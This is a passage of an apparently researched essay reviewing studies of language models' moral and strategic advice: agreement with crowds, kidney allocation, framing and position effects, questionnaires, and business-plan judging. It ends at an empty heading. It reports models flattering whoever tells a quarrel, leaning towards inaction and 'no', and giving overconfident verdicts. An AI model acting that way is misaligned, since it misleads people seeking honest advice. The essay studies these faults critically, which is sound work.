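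The models came close to the commenters when at least nine in ten commenters agreed. When the commenters split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the council, much larger than if the verdicts had been decided by coin toss. Chance explains only part of this gap, since two samples of 32 people from the same evenly divided public would typically differ by about 0.10. According to the preprint by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), even the best models often gave a single verdict in these cases, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

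Some of the widening gap between models and people is arithmetic. A model that keeps giving the same verdict gets further from the crowd as the crowd divides, even if the quality of its reasoning doesn't change. The result shows only that the models don't become less decided when people do, not that they reason worse about hard cases.

### Ten values and the other fifty

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons. They used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation, then reduced the resulting 3,783 expressions to 60 values with the help of five human annotators. The table shows the five values that the models used most and each one's share of all mentions.

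| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Ten most used values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most used values were the same for models and people. But values outside each group's top ten made up almost two-thirds of people's mentions and less than a fifth of the models'. Some values, such as inclusivity, communication and child welfare, came up more often in the human comments.

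The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human figure reflects the variety among dozens of people per dilemma, and a single comment may well contain fewer considerations than a single model's reply. The prompt also asked the models for a "concise explanation," while commenters could write as much as they liked.

Models may know of more moral considerations than their answers mention. When models wrote their own rubrics for MoReBench cases, they listed many considerations that their answers left out. Zhu and Lazar compared eleven models' rubrics with the experts' in 100 cases and counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only on a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only on the experts' list. The ratio is rough because GPT-5.4 helped decide which considerations counted as unique. Someone with a dilemma sees only the answer and may not know that there is more to ask for.

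Models can also give more varied reasons when given values to reason from. In the preprint, Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values drawn at random, weighted by how often commenters raised each value on that topic. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and the top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Because the values came from the dataset's own comments, this mostly shows that models can imitate a forum when told which values its commenters raise.

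### Two patients and one kidney

Two advisers can list the same considerations and still disagree about which matters most. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, had nine models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Research participants had already made the same choices in earlier studies. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, an article for Penn State's news site, describes these participants as having no specified medical training.

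In the first test, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. When only age or only drinking differed, the models, like most people, chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They were less predictable about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to prefer patients with fewer, which would be an odd moral view, but at least part of this apparent preference may have been for whichever patient came first. Patient A, who was originally described first, had fewer dependents in all three pairs where only the dependents differed. When the researchers described Patient B first, Claude changed its choice in about a third of the 14 pairs.

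The second test used eight types of patient: young or old, a rare or a frequent drinker, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally chose the younger patient, but might choose the older one if the younger drank frequently and had had cancer. DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 chose the younger patient every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the patient who drank less often.

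This is called *lexicographic* ordering because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. For the DeepSeek models, a patient's health or drinking could matter only if both patients were in the same age group. Otherwise, the models favored the younger patient.

Other models were more flexible, and two of the Gemini models ranked the eight types in the same order as people did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked drinking first, but switched to age when the researchers asked each question in a new conversation.

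Dickerson and colleagues also used pairs that had divided people in an earlier study. Most models disagreed with the human majority on several of these pairs. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, while people cared more about waiting time and obesity.

### The coin that models rarely flipped

In the first test, 17.3% of the human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% of each model's answers. This again compares one model with a crowd, and any one participant may have been just as sure as GPT-4o. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the spread of a system's answers is what matters when it advises many people. That is a fair point about a hospital network that uses the same model everywhere, but the figure can't show that the model is surer than an individual person.

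A separate experiment gave clearer evidence by adding the option to flip a coin. People chose it across nearly all the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the coin most among the models, chose it much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. Each such choice shows one person's hesitation, so the contrast can't come only from differences between people.

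Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, told Penn State that people may express indecision "because they don't want to accept agency." If so, some participants chose the coin flip to avoid responsibility. But flipping a coin is also a fair way to choose between two people with equal claims, and an adviser that never judges two claims equal is probably overconfident in some cases.

Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open models on the choices of 132 people, to teach them when to flip a coin instead of choosing between two patients. The models started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The researchers conclude that the models couldn't learn the subtler human preferences. Yet a simple decision tree trained on the same choices predicted them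 about as well as the best of the four models. Perhaps which participants will hesitate can't be predicted from a short description of two patients.

### How a high correlation can hide large errors

Researchers often summarize agreement with a correlation, which can make a model look closer to people than it is. Here is an invented example, with ratings from −4 (very wrong) to +4 (very right).

| Act | People's average (x) | Model (y) | Difference |
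|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing from a friend | −3.0 | −4 | 1.0 |
| Hiding an income from a spouse | −1.5 | −4 | 2.5 |
| Taking a new route to work | 0.0 | +1 | 1.0 |
| Holding a door open | +1.0 | +3 | 2.0 |
| Driving a stranger to hospital | +2.5 | +4 | 1.5 |

The correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²) = 31 / √(18.3 × 58) ≈ 0.95

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two columns. A perfect correlation is 1, so 0.95 looks excellent, but the model is off by 1.6 points on average. The formula subtracts each column's average, so it ignores a model that rates everything too high by the same amount. It also divides by how spread out each column is, so it ignores exaggeration. A model that doubled every human rating would have a perfect correlation.

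Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University and his colleagues compared predictions by text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations, according to the university's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good or neutral ones as better.

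The models' ratings also clustered on a few scores. One model used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Some of this difference is expected, because an average over many people can fall almost anywhere on a scale, while a single rating is usually a round number. The clustering still matters for advice. In the invented table, the model gives hiding an income the same score as theft, which could frighten the man with the trust fund but wouldn't help him judge how serious his secret is.

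### Agreement as a standard

All of these studies use people's answers as the standard, as most of the field does. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgments of carefully prepared scenarios. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate moral reasoning, distinguishes whether a model's answers reflect human values from whether it can identify the right moral principles and apply them correctly to a case.

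These studies bear on the first question, and a model that differs from the average person isn't necessarily wrong. The participants in the kidney studies were mostly from Western, educated and relatively rich societies, and they counted obesity against a patient, which a doctor or philosopher might reasonably refuse to do. The models' emphasis on the years a transplant would add can also reasonably be defended on the grounds that a scarce organ should do as much good as possible.

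Other differences look like faults whatever most people think. Choosing a patient because the researchers described them first, for example, is hard to defend. Someone could believe that younger patients should always come first, but they would presumably have considered cases where the older patient is only slightly older and much healthier. Comparing models with people helps find these differences, but someone still has to judge whether each one is a mistake.

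Agreeing with people doesn't make a model right, either. The forum's commenters hear only one side of each story, and users may upvote a comment for a good insult as much as for good judgment. Models also agree with people most when people agree with one another, and people need advice least in those cases. Russo and colleagues give the example of stealing candy from a toddler, which most people already know is wrong.

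### Advice when people disagree

If 60% of people would tell the man with the trust fund to confess and 40% would tell him to keep quiet, a model that matched them perfectly would tell six in ten such men to confess and four to keep quiet, even though their letters were identical. Its Δ would be zero, but it would be a bad adviser, because most people would want it to give all of them the same advice, even if one of them reworded his letter. So a low Δ isn't a sign of good advice in a contested case, and the models' decisiveness is less of a fault than the studies imply.

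The man could benefit from the reasons a crowd would give. Autonomy and honesty, both among the models' favourite values, are reasons to tell his spouse. The main reason not to is loyalty to his family, which isn't among the ten most used values for models or for people. But a far larger share of people's mentions fell outside the top ten, so loyalty would probably come up sooner in a long comment thread than in several replies from one model. The preprint suggests combining several moral perspectives in a single reply. Such a reply could tell him that people disagree about how much his family's wishes should count, and still advise him to confess.

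Asking a second model may also help, because the models in the Reddit study often contradicted one another. Someone who got two opposite verdicts on the Plan B post would at least know that the question was open, which they could not tell from a single confident reply. None of these studies tested whether readers notice when a reply leaves out the consideration that divides people.

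## Whether moral advice stays the same when the question is reworded

The man with the trust fund should get the same advice as anyone else in his position, and he should get it however he phrases his letter. Suppose he asks a chatbot whether he should tell his spouse about the money. It replies that he shouldn't, because the marriage is happy and his family wants him to keep quiet. A week later he asks whether he should go on hiding the money, and it replies that he shouldn't, because a marriage depends on honesty. Both replies might read well, but nothing in his life has changed, so the verdict came from how he put the question and doesn't help him decide.

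A study that rates one answer per dilemma can't detect whether a model's advice changes when the question is reworded, because contradictory replies could each earn a high score. Recruiting more readers or using a rubric doesn't solve this. Researchers have to ask the question again in different words and compare the verdicts.

### Five ways to reword a question

| Change | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
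| Order or labels of the options | (A) tell, (B) keep quiet | (A) keep quiet, (B) tell |
| Paraphrase | "My spouse believes I'm a consultant." | "As far as my spouse knows, I do consulting work." |
| Yes/no reversal | "Should I tell my spouse?" | "Should I keep this from my spouse?" |
| Action or omission | The spouse will find out only if he speaks up. | The spouse will find out from a letter unless he intercepts it. |
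| Storyteller | The man writes in. | The spouse writes in, having found out. |

The changes near the top of the table give the adviser no new information about the problem, so a different verdict is a mistake. The changes further down are harder to judge. Many philosophers think it matters whether someone causes a harm or only allows it, and intercepting a letter is arguably a worse deception than staying silent. Changing who tells the story nearly always adds new facts too. For example, the spouse might mention turning down a job abroad because of his supposed consulting work. A *framing effect* is a change in the answer caused by wording that leaves the problem the same, so one has to be satisfied that the problem stayed the same before calling a changed answer a framing effect.

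### Forty percent both times

Here is an invented example of a yes/no reversal. Researchers ask a model each of these questions 100 times, in separate conversations.

| Question | "Yes" | "No" | Advice to tell the spouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I tell my spouse? | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Should I keep this from my spouse? | 40 | 60 | 60% |

A "no" to the second question is advice to tell, so the man has a 40% chance of hearing that he should confess if he asks the first question and a 60% chance if he asks the second. Let a be the share of "yes" answers to the first question and b the share of "yes" answers to the second. Then

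effect of the wording = (1 − b) − a = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

average support for telling = (a + 1 − b) / 2 = 0.50

The model's advice on the man's problem favors neither option when averaged over the two wordings. The model is biased towards the word "no," which shifts its advice by 20 percentage points. If the advice didn't depend on the wording, a and b would add up to 1, as 40% and 60% do.

Many researchers instead report a *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two versions. This measure needs more care than it usually gets, because it also counts changes caused by the model's randomness. In the example, the answers to the two questions contradict each other 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), but asking the first question twice, word for word, would produce contradictory answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Most of the flips therefore come from randomness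 and very few from the wording, although the wording moves the advice by 20 percentage points. A model that always answered "no" would never contradict itself on an identical question and always would on a reversed one. To separate the effect of wording from randomness, researchers have to know how often the verdict changes when the same question is repeated.

Either problem is bad for the man. He asks once, and whether chance or phrasing picked his verdict makes little difference to him.

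### A lean towards "no" and towards doing nothing

Moral questions are usually worded so that "no" means doing nothing, as in "Should I report my boss?" A model that is only biased toward the word "no" could therefore seem cautious. Researchers can distinguish this bias from caution by reversing the question so that "no" means acting.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested whether language models' answers to dilemmas changed with the wording, and gave the same dilemmas to people. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285 people. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral ones, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices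 or allow a medically assisted suicide. The other nine set a person's own interest against the group's, such as whether to save water in a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended inaction, and did so more often than people did. This is *omission bias*, the tendency to judge a harm done by acting as worse than an equal harm allowed by not acting. Vanessa Cheung told 404 Media that the bias is well known in moral psychology, so the models showed a stronger form of something people already do.

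Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, which suggests that they were reluctant to act rather than following moral rules. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, point out that in standard dilemmas, acting has the better consequences and doing nothing respects the rule, so someone who refuses to push a man off a bridge could be obeying a rule against killing or could just be reluctant to act. The models weren't passive about everything. In the nine collective problems, they were more altruistic than the participants, for instance more willing to recommend giving money away.

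The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The omission bias appeared again. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no," a bias the people didn't have, so their advice flipped with the wording of the question. An earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o, the model that Dillion and colleagues' raters preferred to Appiah, was the exception. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas about roommates and family dogs, adapted from r/AmItheAsshole.

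The third study matters most for advice because people ask chatbots about roommates much more often than they face life-and-death choices. The first two studies would have been easy to dismiss because the choices they covered were unusual.

### Where the lean comes from

Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to *fine-tuning*, the additional training that turns a model that continues text into a chatbot. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, but the version without fine-tuning showed neither, nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned instead on data from psychology experiments.

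This is a neat comparison, but it covers one family of models, and the researchers say only that the biases "likely" arise this way. Centaur was trained to answer as people do in experiments, and people don't lean towards "no," so one would expect Centaur not to either. The comparison between the raw model and the chatbot is more informative.

If the explanation is right, the bias could enter a chatbot through people's ratings and then go undetected in studies that rely on ratings. Developers fine-tune chatbots partly on people's judgments of how good individual responses are. Someone who approves of a careful reply recommending that a person wait and do nothing can't tell from that reply that the model gives everyone the same advice. Maximilian Maier, one of the authors, told Dolan that such judgments are "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases," and recommended systematic tests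 for inconsistency borrowed from cognitive psychology.

Maier also said that the studies didn't examine how people react to the biased advice. Earlier evidence suggests that inconsistent advice of another kind may sway them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's 2023 article, "ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment," reported this effect for ChatGPT's contradictory advice about sacrificing one person to save several.

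### Case 1, Case 2

A change in the order or labels of the options is the least defensible reason for a model to change its verdict, and the evidence on it is the most detailed. This research began with an attempt to replicate Takemoto (2024), *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, which gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 the self-driving-car dilemmas of the Moral Machine. The models mostly agreed with people about saving more lives and saving humans before pets. They had to answer each question with only "Case 1" or "Case 2".

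Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced the result for the small Llama 2 chatbot almost exactly, but found that the scenarios were unbalanced. In those that varied the victims' ages, for example, Case 1 spared the old people about three times out of four. A model that ignored the victims and always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour the old and, for the same reason, pets, men and people of high status. The chatbot's apparent moral values could be a habit of picking the first option.

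When the scenarios were rebuilt so that each kind of person appeared equally often in each case, two versions of OLMo, an open model, answered "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of them. GPT-3.5 and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters chose the two cases about equally often, as a model that ignored the labels would. GPT-4 was less balanced, choosing Case 1 in 33% of scenarios and Case 2 in 59%. It had fairly steady preferences on several of the dimensions, but the order of the options must have determined some of its answers.

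The next step was to change the prompt without changing its meaning. The table gives the percentage of answers from four open models that differed from the answer to the original version. The last two rows instead give the percentage of cases in which no answer changed across all 16 versions.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels and leave the scenarios in order | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
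| Swap the scenarios and leave the labels in order | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Use "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Ask which case is better "for you" | 14 | 11 | 36 | 14 |
| Separate the parts of the prompt with two bars | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| Same answer in all 16 versions | 0 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| Right answer in all 16 versions, clear-cut cases | 4 | 27 | 23 | 65 |

Random guessing would change half the answers, so the three smaller models were often no more consistent than guessing and sometimes less. Mistral rarely changed its answer when the labels swapped places but did so in 78% of cases when the scenarios swapped, so it seems to have chosen largely by position. With one version of the prompt, Llama 2 changed 97% of its answers, going from mostly choosing Case 1 to always choosing "(B)."

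### How bad is 12.6%?

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. That is hard to dispute for the three small models, but the largest model's results are also consistent with a milder conclusion.

Oh and Demberg ran the models with some randomness switched on, but their comparison doesn't include asking the original question a second time. Four of the most trivial changes (the two bars, three hash signs, a question mark at the end of the instruction and an order never to begin with "I") each altered 11% or 12% of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. It would be odd for four unrelated changes to have the same effect, so perhaps the model would change about 11% of its answers even if the wording stayed the same. Swapping the labels altered 37% of answers and swapping the order altered 19%, so those two changes do seem to matter.

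Requiring 16 identical answers is also a strict test. Even if wording had no effect, a model with an independent 11% chance of changing its answer on each of the 15 new versions would give the same answer to all 16 only about 17% of the time (0.89^15), which isn't far above the measured 12.6%. In practice, random changes would be concentrated in close cases, which would raise the expected figure above 17%, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

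The model's answers differed between versions of the prompt in about 16% of cases when the choice was between humans and pets, 22% when it was between more and fewer lives, 59% for age and fitness, and 70% for gender. A case counted as changed unless all three versions produced the same answer, so pure guessing would give 75%. The model was therefore fairly reliable about saving people before animals and nearly random about whether to save men or women. Most people would be glad that it had no settled preference between men and women. An adviser who considers two options equal should say so, but the model had to answer with one word, so it could only pick one arbitrarily.

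Oh and Demberg write that a model that can't judge a dilemma should ideally decline to choose and warn the user. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model regularly replied that it couldn't choose between the two cases, but the researchers left it out of the results because too few of its answers were valid.

As a check, the study also included clear-cut cases, where the right answer is to spare people rather than kill them. With the original labels, the 70-billion-parameter model got 99% right on average, so it understood the task. This suggests that its trouble with the dilemmas comes from weighing one consideration against another. The small Llama 2 model got 90% right with the "Case" labels but 51% with "(A)" and "(B)," so some of its errors came from the labels rather than its moral judgment.

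Models also prefer certain labels outside ethics. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Llama 3.1 chose the first response 58% of the time and the label B 77% of the time in a set-comparison task. Asking for a justification weakened the preference for the first response in GPT-4 but strengthened it in GPT-3. Searching for the least biased prompt may be futile, according to the article, because different models and different versions of the same model react differently to the layout. If so, it is better to ask in several layouts and see whether the answers agree.

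It is debatable how far these findings apply to advice. People don't ask chatbots for one-word answers about a car with failed brakes, and Oh and Demberg concede that a multiple-choice format may not reflect typical use. A model that writes out its reasons first could be more consistent, and they didn't test GPT-4, the model used in most of the advice-column studies, with reworded questions. But Cheung and colleagues also found wording effects when larger models answered everyday dilemmas, so the problem isn't confined to one-word answers from small models.

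### Asking about principles instead of cases

Questionnaires reword the question more drastically, replacing what the man should tell his spouse with how strongly one agrees that people should be loyal to their family. If a model's answers to such questions predicted its advice, researchers would not need to test thousands of cases.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with the advice the same models gave on 227 dilemmas from a research dataset and Reddit. The 30-item questionnaire measures how much weight someone gives to care, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity. The models ranged from a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one dilemma, an employee wonders whether to report a colleague who keeps underperforming, and advice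 to do so counts towards loyalty to the group. GPT-4o classified which side each piece of advice took, and matched the human labels in 88 of 100 checked cases.

For all five foundations, the correlation between the questionnaire score and the advice was weak or negative. A model whose answers showed great respect for authority was no more likely than the others to tell people to defer to their boss. Jung and colleagues say that people's scores on such tests are linked to their behaviour. Other researchers gave ChatGPT the Moral Competence Test, and its score would need the same check before anyone used it to predict ChatGPT's advice.

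The result is a little less striking than it sounds, because the models gave such similar advice. On authority, all 16 models in this comparison scored between 0.23 and 0.34, meaning they sided with authority in roughly a quarter to a third of the dilemmas. On fairness, they all scored between 0.59 and 0.71. A single model's score often changed by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs. Even a good questionnaire would have had trouble ranking models this similar. The questionnaire's scores would still mislead anyone who used them to choose an adviser, because the models differed a good deal in the values they professed but much less in their advice.

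Jung and colleagues also measured how often questionnaire answers stayed exactly the same after small changes. The figures below are the share that did.

| Model | Paraphrased item | Reversed answer options | ":" changed to "?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

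Only the paraphrase column has a human comparison. Jung and colleagues gave both versions of the items to 144 Americans, who also changed their answers often, and nearly all the models fell within the human range. This test is lenient, since a model failed only if it was an outlier. But it does show that people's answers on a six-point scale also vary with wording, where even a move from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree" counts as a change.

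Reversing the answer options, so that the list starts with "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree," made a large difference to most of the models, though it should make almost no difference to a person. Qwen 2.5 72B kept nearly all its answers when the punctuation changed but fewer than half when the options were reversed, so the order itself affected its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a third of its answers whatever the researchers did, even when they only replaced a colon with a question mark. It would probably have changed about as many if they had repeated the question unchanged.

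### The same quarrel from the other side

Sycophancy, or siding with the person asking, can be treated as another framing effect, in which the answer depends on who is telling the story. Oh and Demberg attribute it to training that rewards responses matching what users already believe. In principle, researchers can test for it by describing the same quarrel twice, with the same facts, once as each spouse would tell it, and asking each time who was in the wrong. A model that sides with the narrator both times has contradicted itself.

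A model can flatter both the man and his spouse without contradicting itself. It can tell the man that his fear of losing the marriage is understandable and tell his spouse that the anger is justified, and both statements may be true. The flattery would be in what the model left out of each reply, so comparing the verdicts wouldn't detect it.

*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) found that models often give no verdict to compare when a question is reworded. Ayad and Mitra had GPT-4.1 Mini write 690 questions modeled on 23 divisive r/AmItheAsshole posts. In each, someone asks whether they were wrong in a minor conflict, such as one with a partner or coworker. They then gave the questions to GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and the larger Llama 3.3. No model refused to answer. Gemini gave an explicit judgment in about 65% of its replies, while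 the other three more often offered insights and suggestions without saying who was wrong.

The study measured human-like behaviour, not sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether the models took the asker's side, but it does hint at how a reply can do so without giving a verdict. GPT-4.1 Mini, which rarely referred to itself, had the warmest style, with phrases like "your feelings are completely valid." About two-thirds of Llama 3.3's replies used many words about thoughts and beliefs, for example by telling someone that the other people "didn't mean to hurt or disappoint you." A model that has heard only one side of a quarrel can't know that. Someone who receives such a reply will probably think they were right, or at least not very wrong, even though the transcript would show no change of verdict.

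It is difficult to decide whether a reply contains a judgment. Two people who labelled the replies agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.45), and the model used to label replies at scale matched the human labels 87% of the time. Any measure of sycophancy that depends on extracting a verdict is therefore also uncertain.

Russo and colleagues limited the problem by having a model retell each Reddit post first. This made their results cleaner, but people who ask for advice tell the story themselves, in their own way. How flattering advice affects them afterwards is a separate question.

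### People change their answers too

The best-known framing effects in ethics come from experiments on people, who are more willing to divert a trolley towards one person than to push one person in front of it, though the numbers of dead and saved are the same. Garcia and colleagues found the same pattern in the two GPT-3.5 models they tested. A model trained on human writing would be expected to pick up human inconsistencies, and it would be unfair to hold it to a standard of consistency that human advisers don't meet.

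This pattern may not be an inconsistency, either. Pushing a man uses his body to stop the trolley, while diverting the trolley doesn't. Many philosophers think this difference matters, and they would say the two versions are different problems that deserve different answers.

Even a yes/no reversal can carry some information. Someone who asks "should I keep this from my spouse?" may be leaning towards keeping it secret, or may have just been told to. A good adviser could respond by putting the case for honesty more strongly, or by asking why the question has come up now. But a reasonable adviser would hardly change the verdict because of such a hint. The hint also wouldn't explain a general lean towards "no", because it favours telling in some letters and silence in others.

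The models did worse than ordinary people on three of the five rewordings (the order of the options, the yes/no reversal, and action or omission) and about as well on paraphrase. Cheung and colleagues also gave the reworded dilemmas to people, who showed a weaker omission bias than the models and no lean towards "no." In the research that Jung and colleagues cite, the order of the answer options didn't sway people.

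Another difference between human and chatbot advice would not show up in any experiment on individuals. Different people's biases partly cancel out, so someone who asks both an overly cautious friend and an overly bold one gets a mixture. A chatbot biased towards inaction has that bias in every conversation, so thousands of people wondering whether to report their employer would all get advice that leans against reporting.

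### Whether newer models do better

Larger models have generally given more consistent answers. In the car dilemmas, the largest of the four open models changed its answers much less than the others. When Jung and colleagues reversed the options on a questionnaire about sexism, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19%. Lazar's group tested newer models and found that irrelevant details hardly changed which features of a case the models picked out. This is encouraging, but a model can still reach different verdicts from the same considerations.

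However, larger models didn't do better on everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the morality questionnaire were less stable under a change of punctuation than those of most of the much smaller models. Cheung and colleagues also found the omission bias in GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5, which were leading models at the time. If fine-tuning causes that bias, a more capable model wouldn't necessarily have less of it, because developers fine-tune all their chatbots. Any improvement would depend on whether developers had started testing for the bias.

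None of these experiments covers the flagship models of late 2026. Comparisons between models and people still tend to use one wording for their main result, often for a good reason. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, from January 2026, gave ChatGPT and Sonnet the exact questions people had answered in earlier studies, because any change would have spoiled the comparison. It acknowledges that the order and labels of the options could have affected the models' answers, and describes supplementary tests for such biases. The yes/no reversal takes little work compared with recruiting hundreds of raters, so studies of advice have little excuse for leaving it out.

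If the newer models turn out to give steady answers, that would remove one objection to their advice without proving that the advice is good. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a similar point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A model that told everyone with a secret to confess would pass every test that reverses a yes/no question or paraphrases it, even though this would be bad advice for someone planning a surprise anniversary trip.

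## Whether strategic recommendations fit the case and succeed

A model that told every firm to make its product stand out, including a firm whose customers only care about price, would be making the same kind of mistake as one that told everyone with a secret to confess. The mistake should be easier to catch in business than in a marriage, because firms make or lose money. But early studies mostly compared the models' judgment with the opinions of investors and other experts. Researchers have only recently compared it with scores in simulations or with what later happened in a market.

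### Agreement with investors

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, tested GPT-3.5 as both a writer and a judge of business plans. For the writing test, they took ten plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European accelerator, a programme that gives new firms money, mentoring and office space. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem the firm would solve, and it wrote its own solution, market analysis and plan for reaching customers. Then 250 Americans with experience in venture capital and similar investing scored the ten plans, seeing either the entrepreneur's version or GPT-3.5's version of each without knowing which.

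GPT-3.5's versions scored slightly higher than the entrepreneurs' plans, by 0.14 standard deviations on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score for a GPT-3.5 plan would beat a random score for an entrepreneur's plan about 54% of the time. The results differed between plans the accelerator had rejected and plans it had accepted. The figures below come from the published regression coefficients.

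| Measure | GPT-3.5's lead over rejected plans | GPT-3.5's lead over accepted plans |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (standard deviations) | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Recommended for acceptance (percentage points) | 7 | 3 |
| Interest in meeting the founders (percentage points) | 8 | −2 |
| Likelihood of investing (points out of 100) | 5.9 | −0.8 |

GPT-3.5 improved on weak plans and roughly matched good ones. That is impressive for a model now several generations old, but the entrepreneurs had already done part of the work by finding a problem worth solving. Writing style may also explain some of GPT-3.5's lead. The researchers had a language model correct the grammar and spelling in the entrepreneurs' plans, but GPT-3.5's prose was probably still smoother. GPT-3.5 also scored higher on qualities other than writing, such as the execution plan, though raters who liked its prose might have raised those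 scores too.

The judging test used 138 plans from a business school's startup competition. Three to five investors had scored each plan on ten qualities, and GPT-3.5 scored it three times with the same rubric. The model's average scores correlated with the investors' averages at 0.52.

Whether 0.52 is good depends on how well investors agree with one another, and they agreed poorly. The agreement between individual judges was 0.25, where 1 is perfect. From this one can estimate how well a single investor would match the average of four others:

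reliability of a four-judge average = (4 × 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 0.57

expected correlation = √(0.25 × 0.57) ≈ 0.38

GPT-3.5 probably predicted the panel's opinion better than one more investor would have. It did best on the financials (0.57) and the team (0.46), and worst on how innovative the idea was (0.21), whether it met a real customer need (0.24) and the potential return (0.25). An investor would most want help with those last three.

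Agreement with investors has the same weakness as agreement with the public. If investors and GPT-3.5 both rate a certain kind of plan highly, they will agree whether or not firms with such plans succeed. Felipe Csaszar and two other colleagues made this point about the 0.52 in a later paper, where they replaced expert opinion with real outcomes.

### One judgment and many

Anil Doshi and three other researchers tested how far a chatbot's single answer about which of two business models is better can be trusted, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*. They had language models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI compare business models in pairs and say which was more likely to succeed. One study used 60 business models written by an AI, and another used 60 from a competition.

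Each pair appeared in both orders. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistent model, picking the same business model both times in 80.9% of pairs, while Claude 2 did so in 42.2%. In the second study, the rates ranged from 78.1% for Llama 3 to 29.9% for GPT-3.5. Random guessing would give 50%, and always choosing whichever option came first would give 0%. GPT-3.5 therefore picked the option in the same position both times in about seven pairs out of ten. Some models similarly chose by position between "Case 1" and "Case 2" in the self-driving-car dilemmas.

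Combining many evaluations from different models, roles and prompts greatly improved agreement with the experts' judgments, giving a correlation of about 0.67 in both studies. The number of evaluations mattered more than their variety. In the first study, however, agreement was weaker (0.46) when the researchers compared only the order of the business models, about the same as non-experts' agreement with the experts.

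Showing each pair in both orders removes most of the effect of a preference for the first option, but pooling the models' answers can't remove a preference they all share.

### The same strategy for every firm

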